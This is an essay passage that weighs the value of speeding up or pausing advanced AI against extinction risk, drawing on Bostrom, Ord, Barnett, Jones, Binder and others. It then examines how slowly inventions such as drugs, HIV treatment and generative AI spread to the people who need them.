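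### What delay costs and what extinction costs

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so energy that could have supported worthwhile lives goes to waste each year that humanity delays settling space. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10^13. With advanced technology, one star might power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for every second.

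He gives a more conservative estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind. If each star supports ten billion biological humans, every second of delay still means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

On these figures alone, speeding up technology would be more valuable than almost any other cause. But extinction would prevent all of these lives, while a delay would prevent only the earliest ones. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions now are likely to delay the settlement of space by decades at most. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

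If the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and so does an extra percentage point of extinction risk. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. The number of people per star makes no difference, because it scales both losses equally. The result depends on how long the future could last and whether a life in a million years counts as much as a life today.

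Bostrom says his conclusion would hold under some discounting of future lives, but not at the rates economists often use. At 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so to be worthwhile the delay has to raise the chance of survival by about 1% instead of by a billionth.

The paper separately considers person-affecting views. On these views, if nobody then alive would live to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people living at the time. Bostrom called this a large disaster but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

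However, he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that a cure for ageing or very rapid technological change would let some of those people live long enough. They might then gain billions of years of subjective experience, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal. Someone who cares only about those people has to want speed as well as safety, since they gain nothing if humanity reaches the stars after they die. If the goal is instead the greatest total well-being, whoever has it, safety should come first whenever the two conflict.

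### Bringing the whole future forward

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks how valuable it would be to advance all progress, so that science, technology, institutions and morals reached each stage a little earlier. He draws humanity's future as a curve showing the value of life at each moment over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and advancing progress shifts the curve to the left.

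The result depends on whether the end of the curve moves too. Let v0 be the value of a year at today's level, vτ the value of a year at the level humanity reaches just before its end, and δt the time gained. Then the change in total value is roughly

- (vτ − v0) · δt if humanity ends on the same date as before;
- −v0 · δt if its end comes forward as well.

If a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end would be worth 10, the value of advancing progress by one year depends on whether the end date moves. With a fixed end date, humanity trades a year like this one for a year like its last, a gain of 9. If the end comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year like this one and gets nothing in return, a loss of 1. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay by the same author, compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.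 The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

Faster progress would probably bring humanity's end sooner if the cause were nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a fatal invention, but it wouldn't change the date of an asteroid impact or the death of the sun. Ord argues that anyone who wants faster progress for the sake of the long-term future needs a view on which kind of end is more likely, and that historical evidence of rising living standards doesn't provide one. He doesn't claim to know the answer himself.

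This helps explain why the person-affecting argument for speed doesn't apply to humanity as a whole. A patient will die on a nearly fixed date without a cure, so an earlier cure can save her. But if the danger to humanity comes from AI itself, building AI sooner also brings the danger sooner.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause. Suppose that AI will either kill everyone at the transition or lead to a long future with a fixed end, and that a one-year pause doesn't change the odds. The pause gains a year of ordinary life if the catastrophe happens and loses a year of the best life if it doesn't. If a year of the best life is worth ten times a year of ordinary life, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 90%. So a pause has to improve the odds to be worth much.

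The value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future, but neither of Ord's results does. A permanent speed-up, such as one that makes every later stage arrive 1% faster, could also be worth more the longer the future is. But if someone else would have made the same breakthrough a few years later, the speed-up is only a one-off advance. Ord also makes an exception for an advance that lets humanity avoid some of the danger it would have faced.

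### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, rejects the argument from the far future. He says that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and that nobody would accept a terrible war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He concludes that we should judge AI mainly by its effects on people alive today, because those are the only effects we can predict with any reliability.

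Extinction is unusual, though, because its main long-term effect is easy to predict: humanity doesn't recover. Someone who wants to prevent it needs to forecast only the dangers of the next few decades. They still have to know whether a delay would reduce those dangers, and Barnett's scepticism has more force on that question.

Barnett also argues that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* applies to an asteroid strike but not to AI. An asteroid might leave the Earth with no intelligent life, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build a civilisation that spread through space. He considers this outcome a disaster for eight billion people but not the loss of the whole future.

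But existential risk, as Bostrom defines it, also covers a permanent, drastic loss of potential, and machines that filled the galaxy with something worthless would cause such a loss. One version of this worry is that the machines might not be conscious. Barnett replies that biology has no special power to create moral value. But even conscious machines could have miserable lives or care about nothing worthwhile.

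The replacement would also have to be almost exactly as good as the original. If it were 99% as good and the future lasted a billion years, cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 100,000 years. A stronger defence for Barnett is that nobody knows which civilisation would be better. Someone who expects the two to be equally good on average can compare only the effects on people alive now.

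He adds that any AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of enormous good. An AI that could wipe out humanity with advanced nanotechnology could use it to cure ageing instead. This is a reason to expect both the benefits and the dangers to be large, but it doesn't show which is more likely. Extinction is also permanent, whereas humanity can still enjoy a benefit that comes late, even though some people will have died waiting for it.

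Barnett then compares the lives lost to delay with the lives saved by reducing the risk of extinction. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in those ten years. At today's rate the number is about 620 million, but his conclusion still holds, because cutting the risk to eight billion people by one point saves only 80 million lives in expectation. On a simple count, each year of delay has to reduce the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save more lives than it loses. This assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so the true threshold is lower.

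He doubts that delay would achieve even this. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and is becoming safer the way planes, lifts and anaesthesia did, through wide use and fixing what went wrong. But engineers could learn from plane crashes, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Developers can still learn a great deal from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how much of that will apply to stronger ones.

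Barnett also asks supporters of delay to show that delaying would put the world on a permanently better path and not just postpone an inevitable handover to AI. This is a fair demand, and Ord's analysis supports it. A delay can meet it by making extinction less likely, because the difference between survival and extinction is permanent.

Barnett knows of no case in which great caution before a momentous change proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. But history can't contain a case in which people ignored a correct warning of human extinction. His point about enforcement, which Bostrom also raised, is stronger. A pause might require coercive powers, and governments might keep them long after the pause ended, which would harm future generations too.

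### Dangers that superintelligence could end

On the impersonal view, speed matters more if the world is already dangerous and superintelligence would make it safer. Nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could destroy civilisation in any year. A superintelligent system might prevent wars, stop pandemics early or defend people against other AI systems, so delaying it could leave humanity exposed to these dangers for longer.

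Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come from making a change and which other writers call transition risks. A family living below a weak dam faces a state risk that grows with every year they stay. If the only way out is across a damaged bridge, crossing it is a step risk. The family may be wise to repair the bridge first, but not to spend so long on it that the dam becomes the greater danger.

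*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI, but it gives a reason to doubt this. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no civilisation spreading among them, so some stage in becoming one must be very hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of us, it probably isn't the arrival of an AI that takes over and expands into space, because we would see such AIs elsewhere. Some other danger may therefore be larger than we think.

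Readers of the notes raised two good objections. The first is that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, which suggests that the hard stage is behind us. The second is that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its planet. The argument gives some reason to worry about other dangers, but we can't use it to estimate how likely they are in a given year.

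Binder's model, which the previous section mentioned for its warning about selfish actors, gives a rule for weighing the two kinds of risk. Let h be the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys humanity, and let p be the chance that a launch today would do so. Waiting a year exposes humanity to h but raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional yearly gain in 1 − p is greater than h, and the best time to launch is when they are equal. If p falls at a continuous rate r, this happens at

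p = h/(h + r)

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. This is a proportional gain of 2.5%, far more than the 0.1% lost to other dangers. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the risk is about 0.9%. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch.

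We can use the same reasoning to compare several views of what is lost by a delay. All the cases below start from a 20% risk that falls 10% a year.

| What is lost by waiting | Loss per year | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of a billion-year future, with no other danger | One billionth | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |
| Background hazard of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
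| Background hazard of 1% | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Background hazard of 0.1%, with the future discounted at 1% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| Existing people, dying at today's rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Existing people, dying at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |

The two rows on existing people come from the life-expectancy models. Counting future generations can favour a shorter or a longer wait, depending on the yearly chance that dangers other than AI destroy humanity. Someone who counts future generations and puts that chance at 1% should launch sooner than someone who counts only existing people and uses today's death rate. If the chance is much lower, someone who counts future generations should wait for decades.

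Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all the other dangers. If it ended only half of a 0.1% hazard, the acceptable risk at launch would drop from 0.9% to about 0.5%, assuming a future twice as long is twice as good. He also treats all successful launches as equally good and ignores outcomes worse than extinction. Some of the background hazard may come from weaker AI systems, in which case hurrying towards superintelligence could increase that hazard.

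### How much extinction risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

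In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. The ratio of the two rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra goods. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

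| γ | Time using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never use the AI, whichever value of γ is right. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption is worth more to them, but only if poor people share in the growth.

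In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the AI can also reduce ordinary mortality. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Its last two columns cover an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
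|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, but longer life is still worth a great deal. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can reasonably risk some of their present years for that. The case for taking large risks therefore rests mainly on medicine rather than wealth, unless γ is close to 1.

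Giving more weight to future generations lowers these limits if AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, less discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But he shows that this faster growth isn't essential to a high limit. If the same number of people were born each year and AI doubled the length of every life, someone who gave all generations equal weight would accept a risk of up to 50%.

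The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the two papers compare different options. In Jones's model, society either adopts AI or never does, so refusing it denies longer lives to every future generation. In Bostrom's argument, a careful civilisation gets the same benefits later, and only the people who die in the meantime miss them. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and that his limits apply once it can no longer be reduced.

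A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model in this direction and adds the option of a pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases. Jones later asked how much society should spend on reducing the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student thesis that builds on his work, reports that he found a risk of around 1% would justify spending about 2% of GDP.

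### Whether growth shortens a dangerous period

In Jones's models, growth is dangerous and stopping it is safe, but Aschenbrenner (2019) argues in *Existential Risk and Growth* that growth can also make humanity safer. In his model, consumption creates existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value staying alive more and another holiday or car less, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The risk can then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has done in some countries.

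Humanity may now be in the middle of this curve, with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth raises the danger in the short run but gets humanity through this dangerous period sooner. In the model, this happens even if people don't care about distant generations, because they want safety for themselves. But if danger grows too quickly as the economy expands, and new safety ideas become too hard to find, a catastrophe is inevitable however fast the economy grows.

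*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a simpler version in which humanity's yearly risk of destroying itself depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a century of technological development in which the risk is 0.2% a year, which adds up to an 18% chance of destroying itself on the way. If it develops twice as fast, it spends only 50 years at risk, and the chance falls to 9.5%. If it stops developing during that period, the risk continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

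This holds only if the later technology is safer and everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve over time, but no sooner when technology advances faster. Danger in year t is then the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because danger falls too slowly.

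For AI, much depends on whether safety research keeps pace when capabilities advance faster. It might if better AI systems do much of the research. Laws, international agreements and public understanding are more likely to take just as long to develop, even if AI advances faster.

The argument also depends on societies responding sensibly to their own wealth. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objection appears in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, points out that the danger in Aschenbrenner's early model comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Both objections apply to AI, since a rich country afraid of falling behind may not spend its wealth on safety.

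All of this concerns state risk. If the danger comes from developing a new technology, faster progress may not help. In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled this danger at any moment as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total danger over the whole course of development by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total, because humanity runs the same dangerous experiments in a shorter time. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger, which could happen if people have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

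The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. But the safest rate could be above zero and still be well below the current rate.

Suppose that, at today's pace, the total danger is 1% from other causes in the years before superintelligence and 20% from the transition. If ζ is 2, the safest pace is a little over a fifth of today's, which cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from about 19% to 9%. Faster progress would be safer only if the two dangers were swapped, or if ζ were no more than about 1.

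Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a single AI laboratory. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds state risk, and each gain in capability adds step risk. Slowing down therefore increases total state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless the laboratory uses the extra time for safety research. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

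Gan supposes that a regulator limits the monthly danger and allows a total delay of no more than 12 months. To stay within the limit on danger, the laboratory has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous through safety research. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety. The schedule allows 30 months in all, but the laboratory needs some of that time and computing power to develop the model.

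One solution is to work only on safety at first and then repeat the full-speed path. Because available computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within both limits. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive than Gan assumes, no plan can stay within both.

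The safer plan also delays people's use of AI. Customers receive no value in the first two years and 13% less over five years than they otherwise would have. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, an alternative plan that begins with seven and a half months of safety work reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%.

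## Whether faster invention brings benefits to more people sooner

In most of the models so far, a technology's benefits arrive at the same time as the technology. On one reading, component (b) of expeditious progress similarly assumes that if AI advances quickly, useful products will reach most people in good time. That follows only if invention is the slow part. For many products it isn't, and a year saved in the laboratory may matter less than the decades a product then takes to reach the people who need it.

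### The steps after discovery

Once chemists have a promising molecule for a new medicine, its makers have to prove that it works, win a regulator's approval, start production and set a price. Health services then have to adopt the medicine, and doctors and nurses have to find the right patients and help them to keep taking it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that drug research and development can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. When that work ends, most of the world's patients still have to wait for the drug.

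Clinical trials take up much of that time. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual figures from the US Food and Drug Administration. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 tests for an effect in up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 tests the drug on 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so about 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three.

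AI can help a company find suitable patients and drop bad candidates early, but it can't shorten a one-year follow-up. It might also design drugs with larger effects, which are easier to detect. The number of patients needed to prove a benefit falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a larger benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to detect. If a side effect kills one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 80 people has an 8% chance of including at least one such death, and it takes about 3,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

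Speeding up approval would save less time in rich countries. The FDA aims to decide on a priority application within about six months of accepting it, and companies already use AI to prepare the paperwork. Poor countries often wait much longer because their regulators start reviewing products later. Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a product typically took four to seven years to go from its first submission to a regulator, usually in a rich country, to final approval in sub-Saharan Africa.

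AI can improve a manufacturing process, though someone still has to build the factory. AI has less influence on price. Cheaper discovery lowers a company's costs, but a company with a patent can charge whatever buyers will pay, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Even without better AI, governments can remove this obstacle with subsidies or licences.

Even an approved drug in a rich market can spread slowly. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, in 2022 and hoped for annual sales of over $1 billion. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), worldwide sales in 2025 were only $291 million.

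After discovery itself, AI may help most with skilled use. A nurse in a clinic without a doctor could use a phone to check a diagnosis or a dose, if the clinic has a connection and the system works in her language.

Speeding up one step can also merely lengthen the queue for the next. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year, and AI raises the supply of candidates from 100 to 300. Patients get no more medicines unless someone can identify the most promising 100 to test. If better selection raised the pass rate in phase 2 from 33% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield about 50% more medicines.

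### Earlier invention against faster spread

In an invented example, a treatment would prevent a million deaths a year if everyone who needed it had it. On route A, researchers have the treatment in year 2, but it takes another 30 years to reach everyone. On route B, they have it in year 6, and it reaches everyone 10 years later. On each route, coverage grows by a constant amount each year until it is complete.

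Route A prevents more deaths at first. By year 8 it has prevented 600,000 and Route B 200,000. But from then on B covers more people, and its total passes A's at about year 11.5. By year 32, when A reaches everyone, A has prevented 15 million deaths and B 21 million.

To get the general rule, let N be the number of deaths the treatment prevents each year at full coverage, t0 the year of invention, L the number of years it takes to reach everyone, and T any later date by which it has done so. Average coverage during the spread is one half, so the treatment prevents N · L/2 deaths in that time. It then prevents N a year for the remaining T − t0 − L years. The total is

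N(T − t0 − L/2)

Inventing the treatment a year earlier adds N to the total, and so does shortening the spread by two years. Route A's four-year head start therefore makes up for eight extra years of spread, but its spread takes 20 years longer. Route A would have the larger total only if its treatment reached everyone in less than 18 years.

In the earlier calculation about life expectancy, shortening the rollout by a year was worth about as much as getting superintelligence a year earlier, because everyone waited the full 25 years. When a treatment spreads gradually, the average person waits only half as long as the last person, so L counts for half.

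Real products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The formula still holds if the slow start and slow finish are symmetrical. It is less reliable if the people reached last are the most likely to die, as they often are when a treatment goes to rich countries first. More people then die during a long spread than the formula implies.

Coverage may also never be complete. If route A's coverage stopped growing at 80%, which it reaches in year 26, it would have prevented 14.4 million deaths by year 32, and each year after that it would prevent 200,000 fewer deaths than route B. This shortfall would keep growing, whereas the number of deaths caused by a late start is fixed.

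### How earlier inventions spread

Historical data show roughly what values of L are realistic. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. They used the shape of each technology's usage curve in each country to estimate the adoption lag, which is the time between the technology's invention and its adoption there. The average lag was 45 years. It was over a century for steam and motor ships but around 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

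The trend towards shorter lags supports the link that component (b) assumes, but a short lag means only that a technology has arrived. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 technologies and separates how late a country starts using a technology from how intensively it uses it in the long run. If a country gets telephones ten years late, its curve of telephone use over time moves to the right. If it ends up with far fewer telephones than its income would predict, the curve moves down.

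They found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. In their model, late adoption explains much of the widening of the income gap in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the widening in the twentieth. So poor countries increasingly resemble the version of route A that stops short of full coverage.

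These estimates come from models, and the data include only technologies that eventually succeeded. Many of those technologies needed railways, wires or expensive machines. People can use an AI service on a phone they already own, so it should start spreading faster, though they may not use it intensively.

A successful invention can take years to reach most of the people who need it, as HIV drugs did in sub-Saharan Africa. Doctors in rich countries began treating patients with powerful combinations of antiretroviral drugs in 1996, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between that year and the next. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that about 100,000 of the 4.4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it.

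At first, price alone could explain why most Africans who needed HIV treatment went without it. A year's treatment cost over $10,000 in 2000. Early in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350, but almost three years later about 98% of the Africans who needed treatment still had none. Health services lacked money, tests and trained staff, and some governments were reluctant to provide treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) compared South Africa's actual treatment programme between 2000 and 2005 with one the country could feasibly have run, and concluded that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

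Treatment first reached more than half of people with HIV worldwide in 2016. By 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV (77%) were getting it, according to the United Nations programme UNAIDS. Coverage after 28 years was still below the level that route A reaches in 24 years.

Later inventions did make the drugs easier to supply and use, because a single daily pill replaced handfuls of tablets. Long delays are also not inevitable. The American regulator approved lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV infection for six months, in June 2025, and the first doses reached Zambia and Eswatini that November. The quantities were small, but donors and the manufacturer had arranged the supply in advance, which nobody had done in 1996.

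### Who uses AI

AI is spreading quickly by these standards. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is, broadly, the rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

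| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening and that use in the North is growing more than twice as fast as in the South. That is true of the first quarter of 2026 if growth is measured in percentage points. But relative to where each group started, use is growing at nearly the same rate in both, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. At its latest pace, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level around the middle of 2028, a lag of roughly three years, which is far shorter than the historical average of 45 years.

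The averages hide large differences. According to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency that reported on Microsoft's figures, use in the second quarter ranged from 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore to 13.4% in Thailand. The United States ranked 21st, at 33%. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the country as the world leader in AI innovation, so inventing a technology evidently doesn't put a country first in using it. Use also varies between US states and counties, according to the same paper.

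An earlier study, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, found that the gap widens sharply in countries where output per head is below $20,000, and that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South, and 70.1% have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South.

Differences in internet access and digital skills account for most of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. In early 2026, people in the North were 79% more likely to use AI than people in the South. The difference falls to about 30% among those with internet access and to about 23% among those with digital skills. These last two figures are rough, because the data on access and skills cover whole populations and come from earlier years. Still, they suggest that expanding internet access and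 teaching digital skills would do more to widen use than a more capable model would.

Better models do widen access in one respect, by handling more languages well. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train on, even after allowing for income and internet access. In Japan, the share of people using AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, while models were getting much better at Japanese. National policies took effect over the same period, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Still, this is the kind of technical progress that component (b) needs.

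These figures count a person who asks a chatbot one question as a user, just like one who works with it all day. Microsoft infers use from data on its own platforms and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The estimates are weakest for some of the poorest people, because Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data, including many in sub-Saharan Africa (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

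The measure also omits AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains. That may be one reason estimates of the total number of users differ so much. Microsoft's 18.8% comes to about a billion people, whereas the World Bank's June 2026 blog post *Making AI work* gives over three billion monthly users.

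Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures intensity more directly. Its *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025 divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 7 for Israel, about 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Across countries, 1% more income per head went with 0.7% more use per head, so a country with a tenth of another's income per head would use Claude about a fifth as much per head. The index covers only one company's product, which isn't available everywhere. Even so, the gap between Nigeria and Singapore is much wider than the gap between the North and the South in Microsoft's count of users, as one would expect from Comin and Mestieri's work.

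### Whether intelligence can remove the bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion will remain the slow step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, individuals' decisions to use them, and diffusion through the economy. Laboratories control the pace of invention, but the pace of diffusion depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change and, where mistakes are dangerous, on how quickly people can test the product.

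Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into counts of users. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

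In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead asks how much additional intelligence would help with a given task and what would limit it. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. More intelligence can't remove all of these, but Amodei thinks it can get around many of them over time. For instance, better laboratory methods might reduce the need for slow animal experiments.

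He predicts that powerful AI, by which he means roughly millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates, could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects that are hard to measure. The first COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them within a year.

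That example supports him only in part. Regulators, companies and governments had also agreed to treat the vaccines as an emergency, paying for factories before the results were in and running steps in parallel. Infections were so common that the trials gave results within months. Trials of a treatment meant to slow ageing would have none of these advantages, unless doctors came to trust some early sign in the blood instead of waiting to see whether the treatment worked.

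Amodei is more cautious about the spread of benefits than his headline prediction suggests, and closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. He considers five to ten years a reasonable time for perhaps half of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries, and he is less confident about economic growth there than about invention. HIV treatment took 20 years to reach half of the people with the virus, so his timetable would be two to four times as fast. He cites past campaigns against disease as evidence that determined people can distribute medicine in poor countries. This is fair evidence, but those campaigns succeeded through money and political effort, which a better drug doesn't automatically bring.

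The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will do the work of adoption itself. Electric motors couldn't help factory owners in 1900 redesign their factories, but a company today can ask an AI system to rewrite its old software, train its staff and redesign its procedures. This could make L much shorter than it was for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that someone must still trust the system enough to let it do these things, and that trust comes from experience. This answer is convincing for a hospital or a court, but less so for a small firm that can try a system and drop it within a week.

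Neither side's argument applies to a clinic with no electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak power supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints on adoption in poorer regions. It recommends cheap systems for specific tasks, adapted to local languages, over building frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. If that is right, the people who would benefit most from AI could begin to benefit with little further invention.

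### Mathematics, software and medicine in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test whether faster invention brings benefits sooner, because AI advanced quickly in some fields that need no clinical trials and in one that does. In mathematics, AI systems settled famous open problems, and a computer can check a formally written proof without a trial. This nearly eliminated the step of confirming a discovery, but the later steps remained. A theorem helps people outside mathematics only if someone finds a use for it and builds a product.

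Software can reach ordinary users sooner because developers can test a program in minutes and deliver it to anyone with an internet connection. According to Microsoft, programmers sent 380 million batches of code changes to the hosting service GitHub in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. The number of accepted changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

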